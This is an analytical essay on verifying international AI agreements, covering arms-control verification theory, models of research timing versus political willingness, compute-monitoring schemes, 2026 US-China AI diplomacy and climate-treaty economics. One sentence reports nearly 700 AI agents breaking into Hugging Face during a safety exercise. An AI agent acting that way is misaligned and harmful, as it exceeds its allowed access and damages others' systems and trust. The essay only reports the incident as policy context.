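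The trade-off eased in the third case. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles that traveled on mobile launchers, which satellites could not follow reliably. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere." The Soviet Union refused, and the United States eventually concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial processes. After the talks broke down, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory for ways to monitor the gates of a missile factory. The resulting arrangement limited continuous monitoring to one production site on each side. At the Soviet plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of a permitted missile that looked much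 like it.

Here one side's research addressed the fear that stood in the way, but the device doesn't fully explain the outcome. Soviet political leaders had also decided that their generals were resisting inspections largely to hide waste and disorganization, whose exposure would be embarrassing but would hardly affect the balance of power. That reassessment might have been enough for some inspections even without the sensor, which might have made little difference under the previous leadership. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues that political uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can enable arms control.

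### Better monitoring as better spying

Vaynman applied the theory to new technology in 2021 and reached a fairly pessimistic conclusion. Tools that watch from outside a country make agreements more likely because they add no exposure. For tools that need access, accuracy matters less than what she calls demonstrable control, the ability to limit what a tool collects and to prove to the other side that the limit holds. She compares a human inspector with a mounted camera. The host can decide where the inspector walks, but can't stop him from turning his head or find out what he remembers. But the camera's resolution and line of sight can be fixed in advance.

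Vaynman's third factor is concealment. If a technology makes violations easier to hide, the verifier will demand closer inspection, but if it helps the prover hide unrelated secrets, the prover can allow more access. She expects most innovations to do some of both.

On this basis she judged that small satellites would help arms control. Drones would help when a state used them from outside another's territory, but would probably hurt if an agreement let them fly over it, because the host could not be sure where they went or what they recorded. She expected AI to make agreements less likely overall, even though it speeds up the analysis of satellite images. The monitored state could not tell what an algorithm might infer from seemingly harmless pieces of data. The monitoring state would not want to reveal the algorithm, which might have other military uses, and could not fully explain a neural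 network's output even if it did.

The AI systems Vaynman discussed mostly classified or forged images, so her estimates of their accuracy are out of date. Her point about control remains more relevant, because a more capable system can infer more from the same data. It applies to any AI inspector, since the prover would need to confirm that the system kept and passed on nothing beyond its answer. Vaynman suggests that rivals build such tools together from the start. She also thinks that familiar cameras and human inspectors may remain the main way to verify treaties, because governments understand what a rival could steal with them.

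### Objections to the theory

Some scholars doubt that inspections could have proved that Iraq had no weapons programs. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have watched every possible site, and that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reached its findings at modest cost. The group's success shows that sufficient transparency was physically possible, but it might require as much access as the group had after Iraq's government fell.

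Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, puts more weight on what states want from negotiations. He identifies three purposes, disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that the Nixon administration combined them in the ABM Treaty. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so the desire for advantage can't by itself explain why agreements are rare. They make a similar reply about domestic politics, arguing that if inspections carried no security risk, each government could accept monitoring strict enough to satisfy the other side's hawks.

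These replies work only if some deal would be better for both sides than none. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before it is useful to ask how to enforce one, and finds that they do not seem open to one today. In the earlier illustration, a state that expects to win the race might value what it gives up by restraining itself at 10 instead of 6. It would then lose from the deal even with a tool that exposed nothing, since 9 − 10 = −1.

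States give up even more when the technology also has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that states want to limit military technology without losing its valuable civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model leaves out the economic losses from such limits. For example, the interwar powers could have made mechanized armies easy to monitor without inspectors by banning all motor vehicles, but the economic loss might have been too great. Similarly, satellites might be able to check much of an agreement to shut down large data centers, but both states would lose the commercial services those data centers provide.

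## When earlier development brings earlier adoption

A coordination tool enters use only after two separate waits are over. Engineers have to make it work, and governments have to become willing to rely on it. Let D be the date of technical readiness, when the tool works well enough, against a party trying to cheat, to support a given agreement. Let W be the date of political willingness, when the last required party becomes ready to accept that agreement if adequate tools exist. Installing the equipment then takes a further time, I. The date of adoption is

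T = max(D, W) + I,

where max means the later of the two dates.

Suppose a tool will be ready in year 4 and will take one year to install once governments are willing to adopt it. If they become willing in year 6, adoption comes in year 7, even if a laboratory finishes the tool in year 1. If they become willing in year 2, finishing the tool in year 1 moves adoption from year 5 to year 3. This saves two years rather than three because the finished tool goes unused for a year until the governments are willing.

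Research therefore saves time directly only when D comes last. It can also save time indirectly, if having a working tool makes governments willing sooner. Each month cut from installation brings adoption a month earlier, whichever date comes last, because installation starts after both.

### When nobody knows the date of willingness

People who fund research have to decide without knowing W. A simple way to represent their ignorance is to assume that the governments have the same chance of becoming willing in every month, however long they have already refused. W then has an exponential distribution with a mean of m years. The chance that they are still unwilling at date D is exp(−D/m), and if they are, the remaining wait averages another m years. The expected later date is therefore

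D + m·exp(−D/m).

The table applies this formula, and a variant of it, to a tool that could be ready in four years or in one. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, and they leave out installation. The savings are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Average wait for willingness | Expected date if D = 4 | Expected date if D = 1 | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6.2 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
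| 1 year | 4.0 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 years, but willingness comes twice as fast once the tool exists | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

If governments take an average of five years to become willing to adopt the tool, finishing the research in year 1 instead of year 4 brings adoption forward by only a little over a year. Cutting a month from the research schedule helps only if the governments would already have been willing when the tool was finished. The chance of that is 55% for a tool finished in year 4 but only 18% for one finished in year 1, so each further month cut brings adoption forward by less, on average, than the one before.

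When the average wait is one year, the governments will probably be ready before the tool is. The chance of this is 98% if the tool is finished in year 4 and 63% if it is finished in year 1. Finishing the tool three years earlier therefore brings adoption forward by most of those three years.

In the last row, the governments' monthly chance of becoming willing doubles at date D. If they are still unwilling then, the remaining wait averages 2.5 years instead of 5. The expected date is therefore D + 2.5·exp(−D/5). The saving is 0.9 years larger than in the first row because the faster period starts sooner. The doubling is an invented figure, and the real effect could be much larger or zero. It could even be negative if a finished tool frightened a government by showing how much it could reveal.

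These calculations treat the governments as a single decision-maker. If two governments each take five years on average to become willing, and they decide independently, the wait until both are willing averages 7.5 years. There is only a 30% chance that both will be willing by year 4, so finishing a tool in year 1 instead of year 4 brings adoption forward by less than six months on average.

Governments don't decide independently, though. A single frightening event might make both willing at once, and its effect might wear off. Suppose that crises come at random, every five years on average, and that each makes both governments willing for only one year. If the tool takes four years to develop, a crisis in year 2 doesn't lead to adoption, because the governments have lost interest by the time the tool is ready. Under these assumptions, adoption takes 8.1 years on average with D = 4 and 5.1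 years with D = 1, so finishing the research three years earlier also brings adoption forward by three years on average.

Preparation is therefore worth most if a crisis could create sudden willingness. In the first model, governments that became willing in year 2 would still be willing in year 4, so a late tool only delayed adoption. Here, a late tool misses the whole opportunity. The calculation also assumes that another crisis will come, and if only one ever does, being late means having no agreement at all. If installation takes nine months and has to finish before interest fades, the tool must be ready within three months of the crisis. But a tool developed early can become outdated, and engineers may have to rework a device built for this year's chips before anybody wants it.

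### What verifiers could do now

Whether AI is closer to the first row of the table or the second depends on how close coordination technology is to being ready. Harack, Trager and colleagues tried to estimate this for several kinds of agreement in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread the training of a large model over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that a treaty might have to cover even military and intelligence uses. They still concluded that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. The table gives their ratings.

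| Agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centers | No | Yes |
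| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A promise to stop training while continuing inference belongs in the fourth row. Here, "without speculative advances" means that engineers know roughly what to build, but not that they have built it. Harack and colleagues expect a few years of intense work to be enough to build it.

One of their schemes has two main parts: special-purpose devices inside each side's data centers, and a neutral data center that both sides build and guard together. While the prover's machines work, the devices produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that tie the prover to specific data without revealing it. Later the prover sends the real data to the neutral center, where computers confirm that it matches the commitments and then test whether the work followed the rules. The verifier learns the test result but never sees the data.

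The choice of design also affects installation time. Adding a new mechanism to chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to produce enough new chips to provide a meaningful share of all AI computing power. Devices placed elsewhere, such as in networking equipment, might optimistically go from design to deployment in as little as several months. Harack and colleagues say that the difficulty, cost and speed of installing the network-based scheme on a large scale are still uncertain. Their time estimates are judgments based on existing research and conversations with specialists, since nobody has built the whole system.

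In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) put more weight on what inspectors could do with existing technology if governments let them in. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting the chips, and installing security cameras to make sure that none left. They could also keep declared chips from joining a large training run by limiting the connections between groups of them. The chips in a group of, say, 128 would have fast links to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry the text that goes in and out during inference, but not the far larger updates that chips exchange when many of them train a model together. This would take only minor changes to existing equipment, and the inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

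Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the approaches they review need years of development first, and they call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order". But they argue that physical access can often substitute for a missing technology. Cameras in declared buildings don't reveal chips in undeclared ones, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers.

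The two works seem to disagree about whether anyone could verify limits on training today. Much of the difference comes from how much access they assume. Harack and colleagues want a method that would be acceptable even in a military data center, while Scher and Thiergart ask what is possible if governments are committed enough to let inspectors in. An agreement that relies on resident inspectors may already be close to technical readiness, while one that relies on sealed devices and a neutral data center is probably some years away.

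On this evidence, research may do more to make AI agreements less intrusive than to make them possible. It could still save time by shortening W. Suppose, again for illustration, that inspectors could enforce an agreement today, but governments would take ten years on average to accept the inspectors. Once a less intrusive device exists, the average remaining wait drops to four years. Adoption then comes after 6.0 years on average if the device takes four years to develop, and after 4.6 years if it takes one. The faster research saves 1.4 years even though a workable method was available from the start. If governments objected to the limits themselves and cared little about the inspectors, the device would not shorten their wait, and faster research would save nothing.

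### The record of willingness in 2026

Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will at the outset, and Harack and colleagues warn that without it AI computations will remain largely unverifiable, but both say little about how soon governments will have it. The best evidence of this is what the United States and China have said and done, and they spent most of 2026 arranging talks.

In May, the Chinese foreign ministry said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). After the two met again in September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, which it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November.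 Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries. Exchanging test methods is useful, but it doesn't require either government to limit its companies or admit an inspector.

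Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had said what these would look like or when the two sides would negotiate them. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

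Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on a rule for military AI. In AsiaOne's wire story *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes a shared position that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government mentioned this position in the written statements it released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

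This is the closest thing to a mutual rule in the year's record, and it concerns military uses, where Harack and colleagues expect verification to be hardest. The leaders made the promise without a tool for checking it. But a promise that nobody can check is easy to make, so it is weak evidence of whether either government would accept a limit that its rival could enforce.

Beijing has been cool toward proposals to slow AI development. Two days after Amodei published his plan for pacing frontier AI development, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He was milder the next day, saying that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and that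 the United Nations should be the main channel for governing it, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). By late September he was calling the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", as Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported.

China's objection is partly about who would benefit. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that the state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" and argued that restrictions on AI development could hold China back. The newspaper has some grounds for this, since Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on technology exports to China. A country that is behind may give up more by stopping than the leader does, because a freeze would preserve the leader's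 advantage. Better verification wouldn't fix that, although different terms might. Guo was responding to American executives rather than to an offer from the US government, so his remarks don't show how Beijing would answer a specific proposal for equal, verified limits.

Company heads have gone further than either government. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both backed Amodei's call. VOA reported that on 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI and urging researchers to leave what he called the default path. These statements matter because companies would have to host the verification equipment and could obstruct it. But the statements alone don't bring W closer, because only governments can make an agreement between the United States and China.

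### How fast willingness can move

Events in 2026 suggest that governments' attitudes can change faster than engineers can build a verification system. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), officials describe quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China in May, after Anthropic's new Mythos model alarmed both governments. A person who had urged the incoming administration to continue earlier talks says it showed little interest at first, but this had "all changed in the past few weeks". The story relies partly on unnamed officials, but the announcement of a dialogue soon afterward fits their account.

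Something similar happened in the summer, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. By September, such incidents were on the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. In both cases a shock seems to have moved the governments within weeks or months, while the system that Harack and colleagues describe would take years.

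So far, though, these shocks have made governments willing to talk. Nobody knows whether a worse one would make them accept inspections or make each race harder for fear of what the other might build. VOA reported in October that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows. If he is right, W is far off unless the relationship changes.

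Even willing governments can take a long time to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in July, lists nine US agencies and offices with some part in governing advanced AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models, making decisions about their release, or conducting diplomacy with China on reducing risks. It describes a similar problem in China. Even a simple arrangement like the incident channel can involve a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

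Delays like these belong in I, along with the time needed to fit equipment. Each government can shorten them without waiting for its rival, for example by putting one agency in charge. Harack and colleagues suggest another unilateral step, keeping AI data centers away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that a later inspection would expose less. That could also shorten the political wait.

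### Unwilling, or without an offer worth accepting

This record may suggest that politics takes longer than research, but research could shorten the political wait if leaders refuse because nobody can offer them an agreement they could enforce. Harack and colleagues argue that without verification, states may be unable to make deals they would otherwise want, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and that effective verification can turn a deadlock into a workable compromise. They cite the INF Treaty as a case in which new ways of checking missiles widened the political options. Scher and Thiergart likewise think that effective verification could help bring about agreements.

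On this view, what leaders say today is poor evidence about W. Political willingness means that a government would accept an agreement if adequate tools existed, but a government without such tools is judging only the options it has now. It may dismiss a slowdown because it would currently have to slow down alone or trust others to do the same. Nuclear test ban negotiators had the same difficulty telling technical objections from political ones.

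Some of Trump's stated reasons fit this view. According to KJZZ, he had insisted before November that regulating AI would hold back American innovation and help China lead. That is an objection to slowing down alone, and a verified limit on both countries would partly address it. Other reasons fit less well. VOA reported that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the summit in Shenzhen. Verification tools also can't satisfy a wish to stay ahead, and Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

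Washington's actions were also more consistent with trying to stay ahead. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) noted that a new US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart themselves say that the United States might not need international cooperation, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong security preserved its lead. An administration that believes this has little reason to negotiate limits on its own companies. It would have more reason to do so if the lead shrank or it came to fear its own systems more than China's.

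We can't tell from the small size of the research field whether a missing tool is all that holds governments back. A government in that position should be eager to pay for the tool, but it might also be waiting for its rival to pay.

A government could give clearer evidence by naming a limit it would accept and the proof it would need, which would take much less work than building the tool. Engineers would then know which claim to work on, and the rival would have something definite to accept or refuse. Bessent's speech, Trump's promise of guardrails and Guo's remarks contain no such offer. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, observed in September that China had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which left the United States to propose many of the topics.

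## Economic models that separate research from adoption

Economists who study climate treaties face a similar problem. Somebody has to invent a clean technology before countries can adopt it, and no world government can order them to. Several economists model invention and adoption as separate decisions, and their work is the closest formal treatment of what research can do for an agreement among rivals. The timing model took as given the date when governments become willing to adopt. In the climate models, each government weighs the costs of adoption against its benefits, and both depend on past research and on what other governments do.

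The analogy is imperfect because a steelworks that stops burning coal reduces emissions whether or not other countries follow, whereas a verification tool has no such effect by itself. Climate models also tend to assume that countries can see what others have done. Harstad (2024) reasons in *On International Cooperation* that a country that breaks a treaty can expect the others to keep their promises until they observe the breach. The main difficulty with AI computing is observing the breach.

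Climate technology also differs from coordination technology in how widely it must be adopted. Barrett (2009), in *The Coming Global Climate–Technology Revolution*, argues that no single technology deployed by a single government can avert dangerous climate change, because new technologies have to spread through markets worldwide. By contrast, two states might use one device to check a narrow promise between them.

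### One agreement for research and one for adoption

In 2006 the economist Scott Barrett asked whether countries could improve on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited emissions, by signing two agreements. One would fund research into a technology that eliminates emissions, and the other would commit countries to adopt it together. He concluded in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* that in general they could not. *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009) restates the core of his model in a simple form, which the numbers below illustrate.

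Take ten identical countries. Each adoption is worth 1 to every country, including the adopter, because it removes pollution that harms them all. Adopting costs the adopter 3.5. If all ten adopt, each gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, but a country acting alone would pay 3.5 for a benefit of 1. The reasoning starts with the adoption agreement and works back to the research:

1. In a group of k countries that adopt together, each member gets k − 3.5. Three members would lose 0.5 each, so the smallest group worth forming has four, who gain 0.5 each.
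2. A group of four holds together. If one left, the other three would no longer adopt, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.5.
3. A group of five falls apart. Each member gains 1.5, but a country that left would gain 4 from the remaining four without paying anything. Larger groups lose members for the same reason.
4. The agreement therefore has four members. They gain 0.5 each and the six outsiders gain 4 each, for a total of 26 out of a possible 65.
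5. Earlier, all ten countries decide whether to pay for the research, without knowing which of them will later be members. Each expects 2.6 on average, so equal shares can fund a project that costs up to 26. A country that withheld its share would sink the project and lose its own expected gain.

In this model, countries can fund research more easily than they can agree to use the results. But a weak adoption agreement also limits the research. Nobody will pay for a project costing 40 because only four countries would adopt the technology, even though the project would be well worth the cost if every country did.

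Funding is harder when each contribution only improves the odds of success. Jaakkola and van der Ploeg model this kind of research in *Non-Cooperative and Cooperative Climate Policies with Anticipated Breakthrough Technology* and find "double free-riding," in which countries leave both the research and the emission cuts to others.

A costlier technology attracts more members, as the table shows.

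| Cost of adopting | Members | Gain per member | Total gain | Total if all ten adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

At a cost of 9.5, every country joins because a single departure would end the agreement, but they have almost nothing left to gain. Rubio (2015), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*, similarly summarizes Barrett's result as showing that membership can be larger, but only when the agreement doesn't make all countries substantially better off.

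### Increasing returns to adoption

Barrett allowed one exception, for technologies that become cheaper or more useful to each country as others adopt them. Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, build on his formula for this case. Leaving aside older ways of cutting emissions, a country that adopts alongside j others, in a world of N countries, pays

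c × (N − j)/N.

With c = 3.5 and N = 10, a country pays 3.5 to adopt alone but only 0.35 if all nine others adopt too. Its own adoption is worth 1 to it in either case, so it will adopt if eight others do, at a cost of 0.7, but not if only seven do, at a cost of 1.05. Universal adoption and no adoption are both equilibria, and every country prefers universal adoption.

A treaty is now much easier to make work, since it only has to bring in enough countries at once. *Getting to Zero* (Barrett, 2022) describes a treaty whose parties switch together only if their number reaches the tipping point. In its example, the treaty would take effect once nine countries had joined, so none of them would risk adopting alone. The tenth would then adopt for its own benefit, so the treaty would not need to punish countries for staying out.

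Narita and Wagner mention Barrett's earlier example of an international convention that set equipment standards for oil tankers to reduce the oil they discharge at sea. Tanker owners gained more from the new equipment as more ports complied, so participation became more attractive once enough countries had joined.

Barrett points out that research may be worth paying for even when the direct savings are modest, if it lowers the tipping point or turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which universal adoption is an equilibrium. Some research does neither. It makes the technology cheaper, but every country is still better off not adopting it. In the example, cutting c from 3.5 to 1.5 would lower the tipping point from eight other adopters to four. Four countries could then form what *Tipping Climate Negotiations* calls a "tipping set," a small group whose adoption makes it in everyone else's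 interest to follow.

Barrett also considers research that countries would fund only jointly, like the two states in the earlier example when adoption was doubtful.

### Letting research lower the cost of adoption

In Barrett's original model, countries either pay for a research project or go without the technology, and the cost of adopting it doesn't depend on how much they spend on research. Hoel and de Zeeuw (2010) let the adoption cost fall as total research spending rises. Evidence from solar power suggests that this is realistic. Barrett cites an estimate by Kavlak and colleagues that research accounts for 59% of the fall in the cost of solar panels, economies of scale for 22%, and learning by doing for 7%.

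The threshold is the amount of research that lowers the cost of adopting the technology to 1, which is what a country gains from its own adoption. Beyond that point, each country will adopt regardless of what the others do. Hoel and de Zeeuw show that if the threshold is no more than N(N − 1) for N countries, or 90 for ten, there is an equilibrium in which the countries split the cost of research equally and then all adopt the technology without any agreement to do so.

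To continue the example, suppose 10 units of research produce a basic version that costs 3.5 to adopt, and another 30 units reduce that cost to 0.9. If each of the ten countries contributes 4 units, each ends up with 10 − 0.9 − 4 = 5.1. If one country kept its 4 units, the improved version would not be developed, and no country would adopt the basic one alone.

| Outcome | Research spending | Cost of adopting | Adopters | Average net gain |
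|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation on the basic version | 10 | 3.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Barrett's two agreements | 10 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Extra research, no adoption agreement | 40 | 0.9 | 10 | 5.1 |

The extra research is wasteful compared with full cooperation, which would achieve more with a quarter of the research. But it leads to a far better outcome than either of the two agreements, because no one has to promise anything about adoption.

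The option of developing an improved version also makes full cooperation easier to sustain. In Hoel and de Zeeuw's model, countries decide whether to join a coalition before any research takes place, and the coalition then pays for the research. If all ten join and choose the basic version, each gets 5.5. If one leaves, the other nine would get only 9 − 3.5 − 1.1 = 4.4 each from the basic version, so they do better to dissolve the coalition and rely on the improved version, which requires costlier research but gives everyone 5.1. A country that left would therefore be 0.4 worse off, so all ten stay. Without the improved version to fall back on, the coalition would have only six members, gaining about 0.8 each.

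The two papers therefore differ mainly over whether research can push the cost of adoption below what a country gains from its own adoption. If doing so requires more than N(N − 1) in research spending, Hoel and de Zeeuw reach the same pessimistic result as Barrett. Even if it requires less, their model has another equilibrium in which nobody pays for research and nobody adopts. They also assume that countries are identical and that research always works.

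Barrett himself later found a second exception. *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* considers a method of removing carbon from the air at a high but constant cost per ton. When countries prefer treaties that cut emissions as cheaply as possible, having this method available significantly increases cooperation.

Rubio's model reaches full cooperation in a different way, by making the research partly exclusive. Members of the agreement share everything they learn, while outsiders pick up only a fraction. If ten members need one unit of research between them, each does 0.1. If one leaves and only a fifth of what each side learns reaches the other, that country must do about 0.83 units to reach the same technology. Costs in the model rise with the square of the effort, so it pays roughly 69 times as much as it did as a member. Rubio finds that full membership is stable when the damage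 from pollution is large enough and not too much knowledge leaks out. This approach would do little for verification, since a state that doesn't want an agreement loses nothing when others withhold the tool.

### When expectations prevent adoption

The treaty that takes effect at the tipping point works well if all countries can commit at the same time. Narita and Wagner ask what happens if some can adopt only later.

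In the earlier example, the technology's cost falls from 3.5 to 0.35 as others join. Suppose two of the ten countries can adopt it now and the other eight only in the next period. If the two adopt now, each receives a benefit of 2 and pays 3.15, a loss of 1.15. If the other eight follow, each early adopter gains 9.65 in the next period. If they don't, it loses another 1.15. With no discount on later payoffs, an early adopter's total payoff is either 8.5 or −2.3.

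If the early adopters hold back, the eight won't adopt either, because each would have at most seven companions, one short of the tipping point. The outcome therefore depends on how likely the early adopters think the eight are to follow. If they put that chance below about 21%, no country adopts the technology, even though it works and all ten would gain from using it together.

Narita and Wagner extend the model to an unlimited number of periods, in which countries can switch in either direction but pay more when many switch at once. Sometimes the starting point alone decides the outcome. If the share of adopters is above a tipping point, everybody eventually adopts, and if it is below, everybody eventually gives the technology up. In other cases the countries could move toward either result from the same starting point, and their expectations decide which. This happens when

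δ² < 4c/F,

where δ is the rate at which countries discount the future and F measures the cost of switching. With c = 3.5 and a discount rate of 10% per period, F would have to reach 1,400 before expectations stopped mattering.

The formula implies, counterintuitively, that patience and low switching costs make the outcome depend more on expectations, because each country then cares more about what the others will do later and less about the cost of switching today. Narita and Wagner suggest that policymakers might sometimes prefer a technology with a high switching cost, since early adopters can't easily back out and the others can count on them. This is an argument for building AI verification mechanisms into chips, because a government could not simply unplug them as it could a box on a network cable.

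Their other suggestion is to manage expectations directly. They interpret the goal of limiting global warming to 2°C as an example, although it doesn't require any particular country to cut its emissions now. They also note that nonbinding talk has been very effective in laboratory games with two players who would both gain by coordinating. If the United States and China both wanted verified limits but each doubted that the other did, a joint statement that they intended to rely on such limits one day might help even before any device was ready, though much less if either had reason to mislead the other.

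### The bargaining objection

In a separate line of research, economists warn that investing before a negotiation can hurt the investor. Harstad gives the example of a country that has already built a lot of renewable energy. It can cut emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to cut more, while countries that have invested less get easier terms. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Countries that expect it invest less, and Harstad finds that the fall in investment can leave them worse off than with no agreement.

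Suppose two countries always split the gains from a deal equally, and one of them could spend 3 on equipment that lowers its own cost of compliance by 4. The equipment would increase the total gains from the deal by 4, which is more than its price, but the country would keep only half of that increase. It would spend 3 to gain 2, so it doesn't buy the equipment.

Countries have made this argument. A Belfer Center policy brief by Harstad quotes a 2008 New York Times report on European countries that wanted to revise an emissions agreement. Those seeking concessions said that countries like Denmark had "a built-in advantage" because they already relied more on renewable energy.

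Buchholz and Konrad (1994), which Rubio lists among the papers on the hold-up problem, shows that a country may choose an expensive way of cutting emissions even when it could adopt a cheaper one at no extra cost. This commits it to cutting little, so other countries cut more. The choice also helps it in later negotiations, because what each side can demand depends on how well it would do if the talks failed.

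Suppose a deal is worth 10 in total and both countries would get 0 without one, so each takes 5. One country then adopts a costly technology that reduces the value of the deal to 8. If the talks fail, that country will now get 1, because the other has to cut more, and the other will get −3. The gain from reaching a deal is 8 − (1 − 3) = 10. Each side receives its no-deal outcome plus half of that gain, so the country with the worse technology gets 6 and the other gets 2. By adopting the technology, the country gains 1 but reduces the total by 2.

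Harstad's remedy is an agreement that lasts long enough for countries to benefit from their investments before they bargain again. In an article from the University of Oslo, he goes further and recommends commitments that never expire but that countries renegotiate often, as they do with trade agreements. If the existing commitments stay in force whenever talks fail, a country with good technology can meet them easily and is under no pressure to accept worse terms. Renegotiation therefore need not discourage investment the way an expiry date does. The imaginary promise to stop training for one year would discourage investment, because each government would face a new negotiation soon after paying for the equipment.

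### Whether the objection applies to a verification tool

The equipment in the hold-up example reduced only the investor's costs, whereas a verification tool lowers the cost of agreement for both sides. If the tool costs 3 and saves each side 4, the deal becomes worth 8 more. The inventor gets half of that, 4, and comes out 1 ahead. The inventor would still refuse to build a tool costing 5, although the two sides together would save 8, because it would pay the whole cost and get only half the gain, like the lone builder in the earlier example.

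Buchholz and Konrad's argument applies even less. A country that has built many windmills will emit less whether or not the talks succeed, so the others can press it for more concessions. An unused device doesn't commit its owner to stop training models, so if the talks fail, the owner has lost only the money it spent.

Some preparations do resemble the windmills, though. A state that moves its AI data centers away from military equipment makes inspections less risky for itself but not for its rival. The rival could then argue that the state can safely accept more inspections. By Buchholz and Konrad's logic, a state could also keep its data centers hard to inspect to demand concessions.

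But Harstad also finds that when countries are tempted to break their promises, the best agreement may have them invest more in clean technology than would otherwise be ideal, because a country with plenty of renewable energy has less reason to cheat. Similarly, separating the data centers might weaken a state's bargaining position but make its promise to admit inspectors easier to keep.

Better satellites improve a state's bargaining position because it can watch its rival even without a deal. The objection is therefore a reason to be cautious about some unilateral investments, but a weak argument against inventing a tool that both sides can use.

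### What carries over to verification

A tool for checking a mutual promise is useful only if both sides use it, so its adoption resembles the exception that Barrett allowed. In the earlier acceptance example, one party gained 9 from its rival's expected restraint, lost 6 from its own restraint, and lost 2 from exposure. That party gains 1 overall if both sides adopt the tool. If it adopts the tool alone, and holds back from training only when its rival adopts too, it loses 2 from exposure. If neither adopts, it gets 0.

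Two similar parties would therefore face a coordination game in which each would adopt only if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If research halved the exposure, each party would gain 2 from mutual adoption and lose 1 from adopting alone, so a chance above one third would be enough. Research on confidentiality makes the agreement more valuable and makes it less dangerous to be the only party that keeps to it. A clause under which neither side switches its devices on until both have installed them would reduce the danger further.

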